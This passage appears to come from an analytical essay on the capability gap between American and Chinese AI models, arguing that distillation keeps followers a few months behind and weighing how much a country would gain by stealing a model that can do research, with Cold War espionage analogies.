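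The gap has been fairly steady. By Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models were on average seven months behind the American frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never less than four. Amodei said more recently that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the gap hasn't changed much since.

Distillation would tend to produce a steady gap of this kind. A follower can start collecting a stronger model's answers only once that model is available, and then it needs a few months to build a dataset and train on it. The follower therefore stays close behind the leader without getting ahead. As the leaders speed up, a lag of the same number of months amounts to a larger gap in progress.

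No Chinese developer has taken the overall lead this way. The strongest public models still come from American companies, and the best Chinese ones remain some months behind. A distilled model can still beat the model it learned from on a single test. Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers reported in 2024 that a model trained on examples distilled from o1 did better than o1-preview, the version then available, on a competition mathematics exam. But OpenAI released the full o1 the following month. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone stronger to make the next breakthrough. Macrakis thinks much the same thing happened in East Germany.

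Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now also build products on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The leaders therefore get some of what the followers discover, which makes it harder for a follower to accumulate methods that the leaders lack.

### What is different about a model that does research

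A stolen design raises the thief's level of technology once, after which the thief progresses at its old speed. A stolen research model also speeds up the thief's research, tenfold in the running example, because the model can do research itself. No stolen document has ever sped up a country's researchers that much.

A research model could also help with the problems that limited earlier thieves. East Germany gained least in the industries where it was furthest behind, apparently because its engineers couldn't use what they were given. A thief with weak staff could have the stolen model read the victim's code, explain it, and adapt it to different chips. The theft might not discourage the thief's own research either, since the model is built to do research. Stealing such a model would therefore probably help a thief more than past cases suggest.

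But the developer still has the model after a theft. When Slater left for America, Britain lost a skilled man, and when German chemists went to work for American companies, they stopped working for German ones. Copying a model takes no researchers away from its developer. The closest Cold War equivalent would have been duplicating West Germany's engineers and putting the duplicates to work in the East while the originals kept working in the West. East Germany would have gained enormously, but it would still have advanced more slowly than West Germany because its engineers would have had fewer laboratories and worse equipment.

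The timescales would also differ. The United States overtook Britain because its population and industry grew for a century, and research moved slowly enough for that growth to decide the outcome. AI can speed up research much more easily than it can speed up the building of power stations and chip factories. If a thief needs two years to build more data centres than its victim has, a victim with a speed of 10 makes 240 ordinary months of progress in that time. Davidson and Houlden's guesses imply that this is close to the most progress software could still make before reaching its ceiling. The victim would lead for those two years, and the thief's larger data centres would start to matter only towards the end of them.
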